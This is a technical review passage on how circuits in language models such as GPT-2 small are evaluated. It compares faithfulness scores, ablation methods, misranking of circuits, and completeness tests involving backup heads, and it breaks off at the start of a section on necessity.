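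Some evidence suggests that luck is not the only explanation. In GPT-2 small, the researchers took 32 prompts on which the model shows a strong gender bias and switched off the gender-related features in the best and the worst of the ten circuits. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits also had about five times the effect per feature, so their larger effect was not simply due to containing more features.

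CircuitKIT addresses the denominator directly by marking a score as invalid when the gap is nearly zero or inverted. I expect this is the right default for a single task, since a meaningless number is worse than none. But if the rule were applied to each MMLU question, it would exclude question 2 and might exclude question 1, depending on the threshold. The average would then describe only the questions on which the corruption worked. The rule also doesn't address overshoot or cancellation when the gap is large enough and has the right sign.

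### Agreement on the model's errors

None of these repairs shows which prompts a circuit gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, then measure how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model in each group. When the model is wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

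GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers used mean ablation to test circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right.

| IOI circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
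| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes. Because mistakes are rare, its agreement over all prompts would still be almost 99%. The gap also appears in the automatically discovered circuits, even though all three methods targeted KL divergence from the model's output rather than the correct answer. EAP-IG's circuit did best, but it still failed to reproduce more than half of the errors, and it has 6,498 edges, compared with 402 for ACDC's.

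Close calls, which any small disturbance would flip, explain very little of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors on IOI. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by nearly the same margin. On these matched prompts, the 26-head circuit agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls explain more of the gap on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For a Llama-3.1 8B circuit with 2% of the edges, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, which is below the 54.9% on errors.

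The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B incorrectly answered 38% of the ARC-Challenge questions used for discovery, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors. On IOI, giving errors half the total weight in ACDC's search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

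However, a circuit with worse average faithfulness can reproduce more of the model's errors. In a small model that completes Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit with a faithfulness of 0.651 reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. The hand-built circuit for the same task had a nearly perfect faithfulness of 1.017 but reproduced only 35.8% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the 26-head IOI circuit. They looked for heads at particular token positions that would reproduce the full model's errors when added back, without disturbing correct answers, and made 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the circuit's agreement with the full model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to at most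 41.3%. Raising the logit of the repeated name until as many correct answers were lost brought it to 20.4%.

With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original circuit did. Many of these depended on the sentence's object, which plays no role in the usual account of IOI. In a sentence ending "gave a bone to", for example, "bone" should not affect which name is correct. But when the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Much of the object's effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, so the original circuit already contained the heads that produced the errors but lacked the inputs that caused them.

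## How the ablation method changes the score and the ranking

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues tested published circuits, varying only the ablation method, and the scores changed substantially. Changing the method can also change which of two circuits scores higher. That may matter more in practice, because researchers use these scores to choose between circuits.

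### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together specify an ablation test. The table shows how two of the best-known circuit papers made them.

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues (IOI) | Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Node, edge or branch | Node | Edge |
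| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resampling | Mean | Resampling |
| Token positions | All positions, or those the circuit specifies | Specified positions | All positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

The two tests agree only on the last two rows. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven papers and found that no two matched on all six choices.

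A branch is one complete path from the input to the output. Ablating branches is the most specific of the three tests. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so branch ablation is often infeasible, and Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

The last two choices determine the expected result. In a clean run, corrupting the complement should preserve the behaviour, while corrupting the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement's should not.

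Two of these four tests therefore measure whether the circuit is sufficient. Corrupting the complement in a clean run is the stricter of the two, because clean information can then travel only through the circuit. When the researcher instead restores the circuit in a corrupted run, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through edges outside it.

### Three published circuits retested

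Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation keeps some connections that the circuit leaves out, such as those from the previous token heads straight to the name movers. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, still with mean ablation and at the positions the circuit specifies. This test best matches the claim about the circuit. It gave a score close to 150%, which overshoots the full model by about half, compared with the published 87%.

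Other changes had smaller but consistent effects. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Prompts where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored higher than those where it comes second.

The score even depended on how many sentences were used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template, and when Miller and colleagues used more, the score rose steadily. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers.

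The Docstring circuit, part of a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's docstring. Its score is the share of prompts on which the correct name gets the highest logit. The original test resampled all the heads outside the circuit, and the circuit scored 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%.

Miller and colleagues found that testing this circuit's edges gives a much higher score with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions sharply lowered the score for both nodes and edges, which suggests that much of the heads' effect occurs at positions missing from the published description. The original researchers might have trusted their circuit less if they had tested its edges with resampling, and more if they had used mean ablation.

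The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, identifies which sport an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves accuracy at roughly 33%, which is chance level because there are three possible sports. With resampling, the fully ablated model and the circuit both have 0% accuracy. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling supplies evidence for a wrong answer, whereas the mean supplies little evidence for any answer.

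This doesn't refute the original finding, because the researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so every part of its computation is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

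One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, which uses it only for each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling replaces the edge's activation with one that carries the same positional information, and the model still works when the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the positional information, so a circuit tested that way must include the edge.

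Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, and all three then recovered it perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because their ablation didn't match the one used to define the correct circuit.

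In IOI, likewise, a circuit tested under zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, the complement still carries the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Mean ablation over ordinary web text would also remove much of that information.

This argument works well for replacement values, but it doesn't show that every choice is a matter of definition. If a researcher claims that certain edges at certain positions produce a behaviour, testing whole nodes at all positions means testing a different claim. Miller and colleagues make this point and recommend that the test match the circuit's description. They see no general answer to whether mean ablation or resampling is better.

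A benchmark can make scores comparable by using one ablation protocol for every method. Mueller and colleagues do this in MIB, where components outside the circuit always receive their activations from the corrupted prompt. This is a reasonable way to compare discovery methods, but it only establishes their ranking under that protocol. In MIB's results, the best-scoring circuits are found with the same ablation that the benchmark uses for grading.

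### Keeping edges the circuit left out

In newer experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a lenient test can hide. They distinguish edge-level tests, which keep only the circuit's edges, from source-level tests, which keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. They argue that most circuit studies evaluate at the level of components or source nodes.

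The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should then produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using separate datasets for words of different frequencies. They then tested only the edges that appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

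The core's accuracy ranged from 51% to 99% at source level, but from 12% to 62% at edge level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

The core is deliberately incomplete, so its poor edge-level accuracy doesn't mean ACDC failed. In the four larger models, the full circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level. But the source-level test barely distinguishes the incomplete core from a working circuit, because it puts many of the missing edges back.

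Both here and in the IOI retest, the more lenient node test, which keeps extra edges, brought the circuit closer to the full model. The IOI circuit is 13 points away from the model's logit difference when tested by nodes and about 50 points above it when tested by edges. Keeping the extra edges therefore lowered the IOI circuit's score, whereas here it raised a score that was too low.

### Replacement values in recent work

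The replacement value has at least as large an effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with resampling, and the circuits' average accuracy under resampling ranged from 42% in the smallest model to 96%. Under mean ablation it ranged from 14% to 68%, and under zero ablation it fell to near chance in the three largest models.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which presents a training method for concentrating a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports an even sharper contrast. The researchers found all their circuits with resampling and retested some with mean ablation. On a Docstring task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B then scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well after a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges. This makes sense because the test then replaces few activations, so the choice of replacement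 matters little. The smallest circuits, which are the most useful as explanations, are therefore probably the most sensitive to the ablation method.

An ablation method that makes good scores easy to get may still lead to a poor explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with mostly zero weights so that their circuits are easier to read. In early experiments, the researchers got good scores much more easily with activation patching than with mean ablation, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. They report that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits. This judgement comes from a few early trials, but it fits Miller and colleagues' argument, because patching from a similar prompt preserves whatever the two prompts share, so the circuit can leave that out.

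The ablation value also affects how individual components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests methods for finding GPT-2 small's backup heads on IOI. It scores each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if the method ranks every backup head above every other head and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gives an AUC of 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with means. The paper's own method measures a head's effect while other heads are also ablated, and it scores between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four values. Some of the sensitivity to the ablation value therefore comes from ablating heads one at a time, and a better-suited method can remove it.

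Another response is optimal ablation, which replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's. If a circuit still fails, the failure can't be blamed on a poorly chosen constant. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the circuits that reproduce the model's correct answers but not its errors. For some Docstring circuits, agreement improved on both correct answers and errors, but the large gaps on IOI remained. The replacement value was therefore part of the problem for those Docstring circuits, but it can't fully explain the gaps on IOI.

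### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A test that lowered every circuit's score by the same amount would not change their ranking. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the choice of test changes the circuits' ranking as well as their scores. They only compare circuits of the same size, since a smaller circuit might score lower just because it has fewer parts.

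Each circuit S gets two scores. The first is its faithfulness F_a(S) under an ablation a, which is the average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The second, Q(S), measures behaviour on 100 separate test prompts. It is the share of answers that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid, meaning that the war ends after it began. For a better circuit B and a worse circuit W, faithfulness misranks the pair if

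Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B)

The researchers always measure Q with resampling, using three corrupted prompts for each test prompt. Only the ablation in F_a changes.

To keep discovery methods out of the comparison, Geng and colleagues edited published circuits. They replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with components from outside it, keeping the size fixed. This gave 180 variants, or 16,110 pairs, for each of IOI and Greater-Than. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked a pair and, in brackets, the average loss in Q among the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

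| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness under zero ablation is no better at picking the circuit with the higher Q than random choice, which would misrank about half of the pairs. When it picks the wrong circuit, that circuit's Q is 25 points lower on average.

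Published circuits can also rank below edited versions of themselves on faithfulness. Under mean ablation, when 5% of the IOI circuit's edges were replaced with edges from outside it, 25 of the 30 resulting variants ranked above the original. When 50% were replaced, none did.

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods on the same tasks: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task, and every circuit had the same number of components as the published one. They compared each circuit only with others found by the same method.

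| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Even with resampling, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs in the wrong order. A researcher who runs a method several times and keeps the most faithful circuit would fairly often discard one with a higher Q.

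### Two scores, both from ablated models

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion", the unusual inputs that a circuit's components receive when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit may score well because it works well on these inputs, even if a lower-scoring circuit better describes what the model normally does.

Q also comes from an ablated model. It measures whether the circuit gives the model's answers while the complement carries resampled activations. The 4.4% for Greater-Than therefore compares two scores that both use resampling, while the 53.4% compares a score that uses zeros with one that uses resampling, so we should expect less agreement in the second case. Neither percentage is an error rate against a neutral standard. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

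Q has some independent support, because it drops as more edges are replaced in the IOI circuit, which researchers have reason to believe in. The original circuit has a Q of 99%, and the average falls to 87% for variants with 10% of the edges replaced and to 48% for those with 75% replaced.

The stronger support comes from ten models in InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. In one of them, task 93, the known circuit has a Q of 99.9%, while variants with 75% of its edges replaced match the model's answers only 11% of the time on average. Faithfulness misranked the known circuit against all 30 of these variants under zero ablation, but against none under resampling or mean ablation. We know which circuit is right without relying on Q, so the order under zero ablation is wrong, possibly because the known circuit relies on constants from outside it, like the positional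 information in Miller and colleagues' example.

The misranking under resampling needs a different explanation, because F and Q then use the same kind of ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence and answer agreement can legitimately disagree. A tiny change in the logits can flip the answer when two options are close, and a large change can leave it unchanged.

Many of these disagreements are also small. On most of the tasks in pretrained models, Q is measured on 100 prompts with three corrupted versions each, so it moves in steps of a third of a percentage point. Among the misranked pairs of discovered circuits under resampling, the median difference in Q was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by at least five points. The researchers set no minimum difference for these rates, and a new set of test prompts would probably reverse many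 of the Q orderings. The results under zero ablation are less likely to be noise, because the median loss among the edited circuits was 14 points.

The metric can matter as much as the ablation. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference raises the misranking rate for edited IOI circuits under zero ablation from 19.5% to 78.7%, but lowers the rate for Greater-Than from 53.4% to 24.6%. Geng and colleagues count a higher logit difference as better, which rewards overshoot and may explain part of the IOI rise. For Docstring under resampling, switching to a probability difference raises the rate from 5.6% to 52.8%. The figures in the first table therefore apply to particular pairings of metric and ablation, and don't rank the three ablations in general.

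### Restoring signals from the intact model

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment. In each pair, the circuits differed by at least half a point in Q, and faithfulness ranked them in the wrong order on both the validation and the test prompts. Fifty pairs came from resampling, 25 from mean ablation and 25 from zero ablation.

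The researchers then restored part of the normal context without changing the circuits. They ran the intact model on the same prompt, stored its activations, and fed some of them into edges that the circuits exclude. They grouped these edges by the node they feed into and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A case counted as repaired if one selection put the two circuits in the order given by Q on the validation prompts and again on the test prompts.

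This worked in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. It worked in 92 cases at the 80% level and in 60 at the 5% level. The typical successful selection at the 5% level restored 17 edges into a single node.

The circuits, prompts and metric all stay fixed in this experiment, so the change in order must come from the restored activations, which the misranking rates alone can't show. The same selections also work on new prompts, so the result is not just a fit to the prompts used in the search. The 5% results are the most informative because nearly all of the original ablation is still in place, yet a few inputs to one node are enough to change which circuit scores higher.

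But 96% is less impressive than it seems, because each case allows up to 50 attempts. If a random selection had a one-in-four chance of reversing the order, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The attempts are not fully independent, and the check on new prompts makes success somewhat harder, but the rate could still be high if the order of two similar circuits is easy to reverse. Most of the selected pairs were close in Q. The average difference was 3.4 points, and four Acronym pairs account for nearly half of the total.

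At the higher levels, restoration also makes both circuits more like the full model, since most of their missing inputs are correct. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored activations may supply information that a circuit could not have computed itself. A circuit that ranks higher after restoration may therefore have benefited more from those activations.

The experiment also does not establish that the order given by Q was right. The researchers did not measure Q again after the restoration, so they compared faithfulness in the repaired context with behaviour in the original, ablated one. In the resampling cases, the original Q came from the same kind of distorted context that they blame for the wrong faithfulness order.

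Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the location of the restored edges matters. A useful control would run the same search on 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If restoration reversed those almost as often, the 96 repairs would mainly show that the rankings are unstable. If it rarely did, the evidence that ablation pushes the score towards the wrong circuit would be much stronger.

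## Completeness: comparing circuit and model under the same knockouts

Faithfulness tests a circuit with all its parts working, so it can't show whether the model has components outside the circuit that would take over if some of those parts failed.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model that has two identical subcircuits, C1 and C2, which share no nodes. An OR operation combines their results, so the model does the task if either one works. Suppose a researcher finds only C1. The faithfulness test ablates C2, but the OR still receives a correct input from C1, so the output doesn't change. C1 gets a perfect score even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

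Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why automatic methods tend to produce circuits like this. Most start from a clean run and corrupt edges, which is known as noising. Corrupting the edge from C1 to the OR has no effect while C2 still supplies the right answer, and vice versa. ACDC drops whichever edge it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become essential. EAP estimates each edge's effect with the other edge still clean, so it gives both a low score.

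The opposite approach, denoising, starts from a corrupted run and restores clean activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising finds both inputs to an OR, because restoring either one is enough, but misses the inputs to an AND, because restoring only one does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. On IOI, the edges they classified as belonging to an OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. Their combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, so the faithfulness scores did not reveal that noising had missed anything.

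### The criterion

Wang and colleagues' solution is to knock out the same components in the circuit and in the model, then compare the results. A circuit C is complete if, for every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. C \ K is the circuit without K, so both K and everything outside the circuit are ablated. M \ K is the full model with only K ablated.

In the toy model, let F be 1 if the model does the task and 0 if it doesn't. To test C1, take K = C1. The circuit without K is empty, so F(C \ K) = 0. The model without K still has C2, so F(M \ K) = 1. The score is 1, the largest possible, so C1 fails. A circuit with both subcircuits passes for every K, because the toy model has no other way to do the task.

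In this toy example, C1 and C2 are both active in a normal run, like two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are instead a case of preemption, where one rock arrives first and the second would have broken the bottle anyway. Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. With overdetermination, it is unclear where to start looking, although Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model in 2024. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still has a measurable effect by itself.

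### Searching for a K that exposes the circuit

The number of subsets doubles with every component. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one would require running both the circuit and the model on a set of prompts. The 72-head circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B has about 5 × 10^21 subsets. Since nobody can test every subset, Wang and colleagues used three methods to look for ones with high scores.

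- **Random subsets.** They drew ten subsets of the circuit uniformly at random.
- **Whole classes.** They removed one class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers. The circuit should then do badly, while the model may still do well if it has substitutes.
- **Greedy search.** They built K one head at a time. Each step draws ten random heads from those left in the circuit and adds the one that scores highest. They ran this ten times and kept the five sets with the largest incompleteness scores, counting the intermediate sets as candidates.

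According to the paper's main text, the greedy search maximizes the incompleteness score. But the printed algorithm adds the head whose removal changes the circuit's own performance most, and compares the circuit with the model only at the end. If the code matches the printed algorithm, a search that maximized the incompleteness score directly might find higher scores.

### What the tests found in 2022

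Wang and colleagues describe all the scores from random subsets and whole classes as small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But greedy search then found sets for which the score, the gap between circuit and model, was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.)

The sets are hard to interpret because they mix heads from different classes. One consists of the two previous token heads, an induction head and a negative name mover. All four sets the paper lists contain at least one previous token head and one induction head. This may mean the circuit is missing other ways to detect the repeated name, as well as further backups for the final step. But four sets are weak evidence, and a greedy search can select heads that contribute little to the gap.

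The claim that the other scores were all small is also debatable. Elsewhere, the paper reports a logit difference of 2.11 for the circuit without the name movers. Ablating them in the full model reduces its logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.4. The score for this K would then be about 1.3, more than a third of the original logit difference. Missing backups don't explain the whole gap, since the circuit was already 0.46 below the model before the knockout. The comparison is also rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

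As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers, along with some of the induction and duplicate token heads.

| | Full IOI circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 13 |
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Scores from random subsets and classes | Small | Large |
| Highest scores from greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

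The naive circuit scores slightly better on faithfulness, probably because the helpful and harmful heads it leaves out offset each other. The easy completeness tests show that it is incomplete. When K is the set of name movers, for example, knocking out K leaves the naive circuit with no heads to write the name, but the full model still has its backups.

### What a passed test is worth

A single K with a high score shows that a circuit is incomplete. Low scores are much weaker evidence that it is complete, because the search may have missed a K with a higher score. The full IOI circuit passed two of the three searches and would have looked complete if Wang and colleagues had run only those two.

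The class test also partly repeats the experiment that led Wang and colleagues to add the backups, so the circuit should do fairly well when K is the name movers. Greedy search depends less on what the researchers already know, but it gave both circuits similarly bad scores, so it is little help in judging which is better.

Random subsets have a different weakness. A subset drawn uniformly at random contains half of the circuit's heads on average, and knocking out that many can disable the full model too. The score is then low because neither the circuit nor the model works. This happened in Prakash and colleagues' tests on Llama-7B, which used random subsets and groups of heads but no greedy search. With nothing knocked out, both the model and the circuit get 66% of the box prompts right.

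| Heads removed (K) | Model accuracy | Circuit accuracy | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets (average of 10) | 11% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Value fetchers (40 heads) | 19% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Position transmitters (7) | 23% | 2% | 0.21 |
| Position detectors (20) | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Structure readers (5) | 58% | 46% | 0.12 |

The position detectors have the lowest score only because removing them leaves almost nothing to compare. With random subsets, the model averages 11%, so even a very incomplete circuit could hardly have averaged a score much higher than 0.1. The value fetchers and position transmitters are more informative because the model still gets about a fifth of the prompts right without them, while the circuit gets almost none. In Goat-7B, the fine-tuned version, the model gets 41% of prompts right without the value fetchers and the circuit gets 21%. Prakash and colleagues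 conclude that both circuits may be missing heads, and mention backups as a possible reason. An incompleteness score is much easier to judge if the paper also reports the model's performance without K.

Hanna and colleagues chose not to run the test on their own circuits because it requires a lot of computation and it is unclear which knockouts are sensible. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) calls random sampling of K an unreliable approximation. That paper and Chen and colleagues both measure how well the model performs with the whole circuit removed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses "completeness" for a test of this kind. Removing the whole circuit tests whether it is necessary, so a completeness score in a recent paper may be unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion.

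### Objections to the formula

In a LessWrong post, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin (2024) argue that the formula doesn't always match the ordinary meaning of "complete". If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap. An unfaithful circuit is therefore always incomplete, whatever it contains.

They also object that the test only removes components from the circuit, so it can't detect whether adding any would improve the circuit. This seems too strong, because M \ K contains everything outside the circuit, which is why C1 fails in the OR toy. But the test does not identify the missing components, and a high score need not mean that any are missing. In one of their examples, a circuit fails because it includes a node that spoils its output, and removing that node makes the circuit "complete".

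Another of their examples deals with backups. A task has two halves. Node A does the first half, and either B1 or B2 can do the second. B1 normally suppresses B2, which takes over only when B1 is ablated. Each half is worth 0.5, so the full model has F = 1. Take the circuit {A, B1}, which contains exactly the nodes that do the work in a normal run:

| K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Score |
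|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit is faithful, but it is incomplete because it can't replace B1 as the model can. The next table gives the highest score over all K for each possible circuit.

| Circuit | F(C) | Faithfulness gap | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
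| A, B1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with all three nodes passes. (Uit de Bos and Arcuschin also list the empty circuit as complete, but Wang and colleagues' definition allows K to be empty, which gives that circuit a score of 1.) The completeness test changes the verdict for only two circuits, {A, B1} and {A, B2}, because the other five that fail were already unfaithful. The test is therefore most useful for circuits that have passed the faithfulness test, and it effectively requires those circuits to include every backup.

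### Comparing the drops

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids the overlap with faithfulness by comparing how much the circuit and the model each lose when K is removed:

D = |[F(M) − F(M \ K)] − [F(C) − F(C \ K)]|

If a circuit is always 0.46 below the model, with or without K, Wang and colleagues' score is 0.46 and D is 0. The drawback is that D can be 0 even when a circuit does only part of the task. In the backup example, the circuit {A} and the model both lose 0.5 when A is removed, so D is 0 for every K. D is therefore meaningful only alongside a faithfulness score.

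The paper applies this test to the IOI circuit, with the three name movers as K. It starts from a circuit without backups and adds heads chosen by different methods. Its proposed method, CoAx, selects the eight heads whose effect grows most when the name movers are removed.

| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With CoAx's eight heads | 0.24 |
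| With the heads that have the largest effect after the name movers are removed | 0.18 |
| With random heads | 0.50 |

Adding the documented backups helps and adding random heads doesn't, so D responds to the right kind of component. But the full model's logit difference falls by only 0.28 in this setting, from 2.57 to 2.29. Even with the documented backups, the gap between the circuit's drop and the model's drop is about as large as the model's drop itself.

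The set with the lowest D also matches the documented backups less closely than CoAx's heads do. The researchers ablated the name movers together with each set of heads, and compared the output with that of a model missing the name movers and the documented backups. The KL divergence was 0.17 for CoAx's heads and 0.46 for the set with the lowest D. Ablating the lowest-D set also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more than ablating CoAx's heads did. The lowest-D set probably contains heads that matter for many tasks. Adding such heads can bring the circuit's loss closer to the model's even if they aren't the ones that normally compensate for missing name movers. A low score for one K can therefore come from adding the wrong components.

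### Do inactive backups belong in a circuit?

Uit de Bos and Arcuschin call the requirement to include backups a debatable design decision. Wang and colleagues define completeness in words as containing all the nodes "used to perform the task". A component that acts only after an ablation isn't used in that sense, but their formula requires the circuit to include it. Heimersheim and Nanda also say backups don't fit well with the usual attempts to define a circuit.

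Whether the circuit should include B2 depends on what the circuit is for. If it is meant to explain how the model produces "Mary" on an ordinary prompt, {A, B1} is the right kind of answer, and adding B2 would describe something that didn't happen. If it is meant to predict what happens when someone edits or prunes the model, leaving out B2 gives the wrong prediction. For example, someone who tried to remove a behaviour by disabling such a circuit would find the behaviour still there.

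Mueller argues that missing redundant components should not be dismissed as a small loss. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so a method that overlooks redundancy would systematically miss the mechanisms behind those behaviours. *Conditional Co-Ablation* likewise argues that an explanation of a self-repairing model must include how other components take over when one fails.

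In practice, the line between active and inactive components is less sharp than in the toy example. The documented backups in GPT-2 small add 0.57 to the logit difference in a normal run and 1.68 when the name movers are knocked out. There is therefore some reason to include them even in a circuit that only has to explain normal runs, depending on how small an effect must be before it can be left out. Backups may also compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so methods that ablate one component at a time could still detect the original component.

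Some circuits seem to have no backup. Punzo and colleagues removed the edges of their animacy circuits from four models and ran EAP-IG again on what was left. The new circuits had a faithfulness near zero in all four. They note that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many edges, or one that a different search objective would find. EAP-IG also scores edges one at a time, so it could miss a group of backups that can replace one another, as the eight backups in the IOI circuit partly do.

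## Necessity: what remains when the circuit is removed

Most later papers that report completeness use a test that takes less compute than comparing knockouts, because it needs only one ablated run per prompt. The researcher ablates the circuit, lets the rest of the model run normally, and checks whether the model can still do the task. If it can't, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. This test disturbs the model far less than a faithfulness test does, because removing a circuit with 2% of the edges leaves the other 98% in place.

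### Four versions of the test

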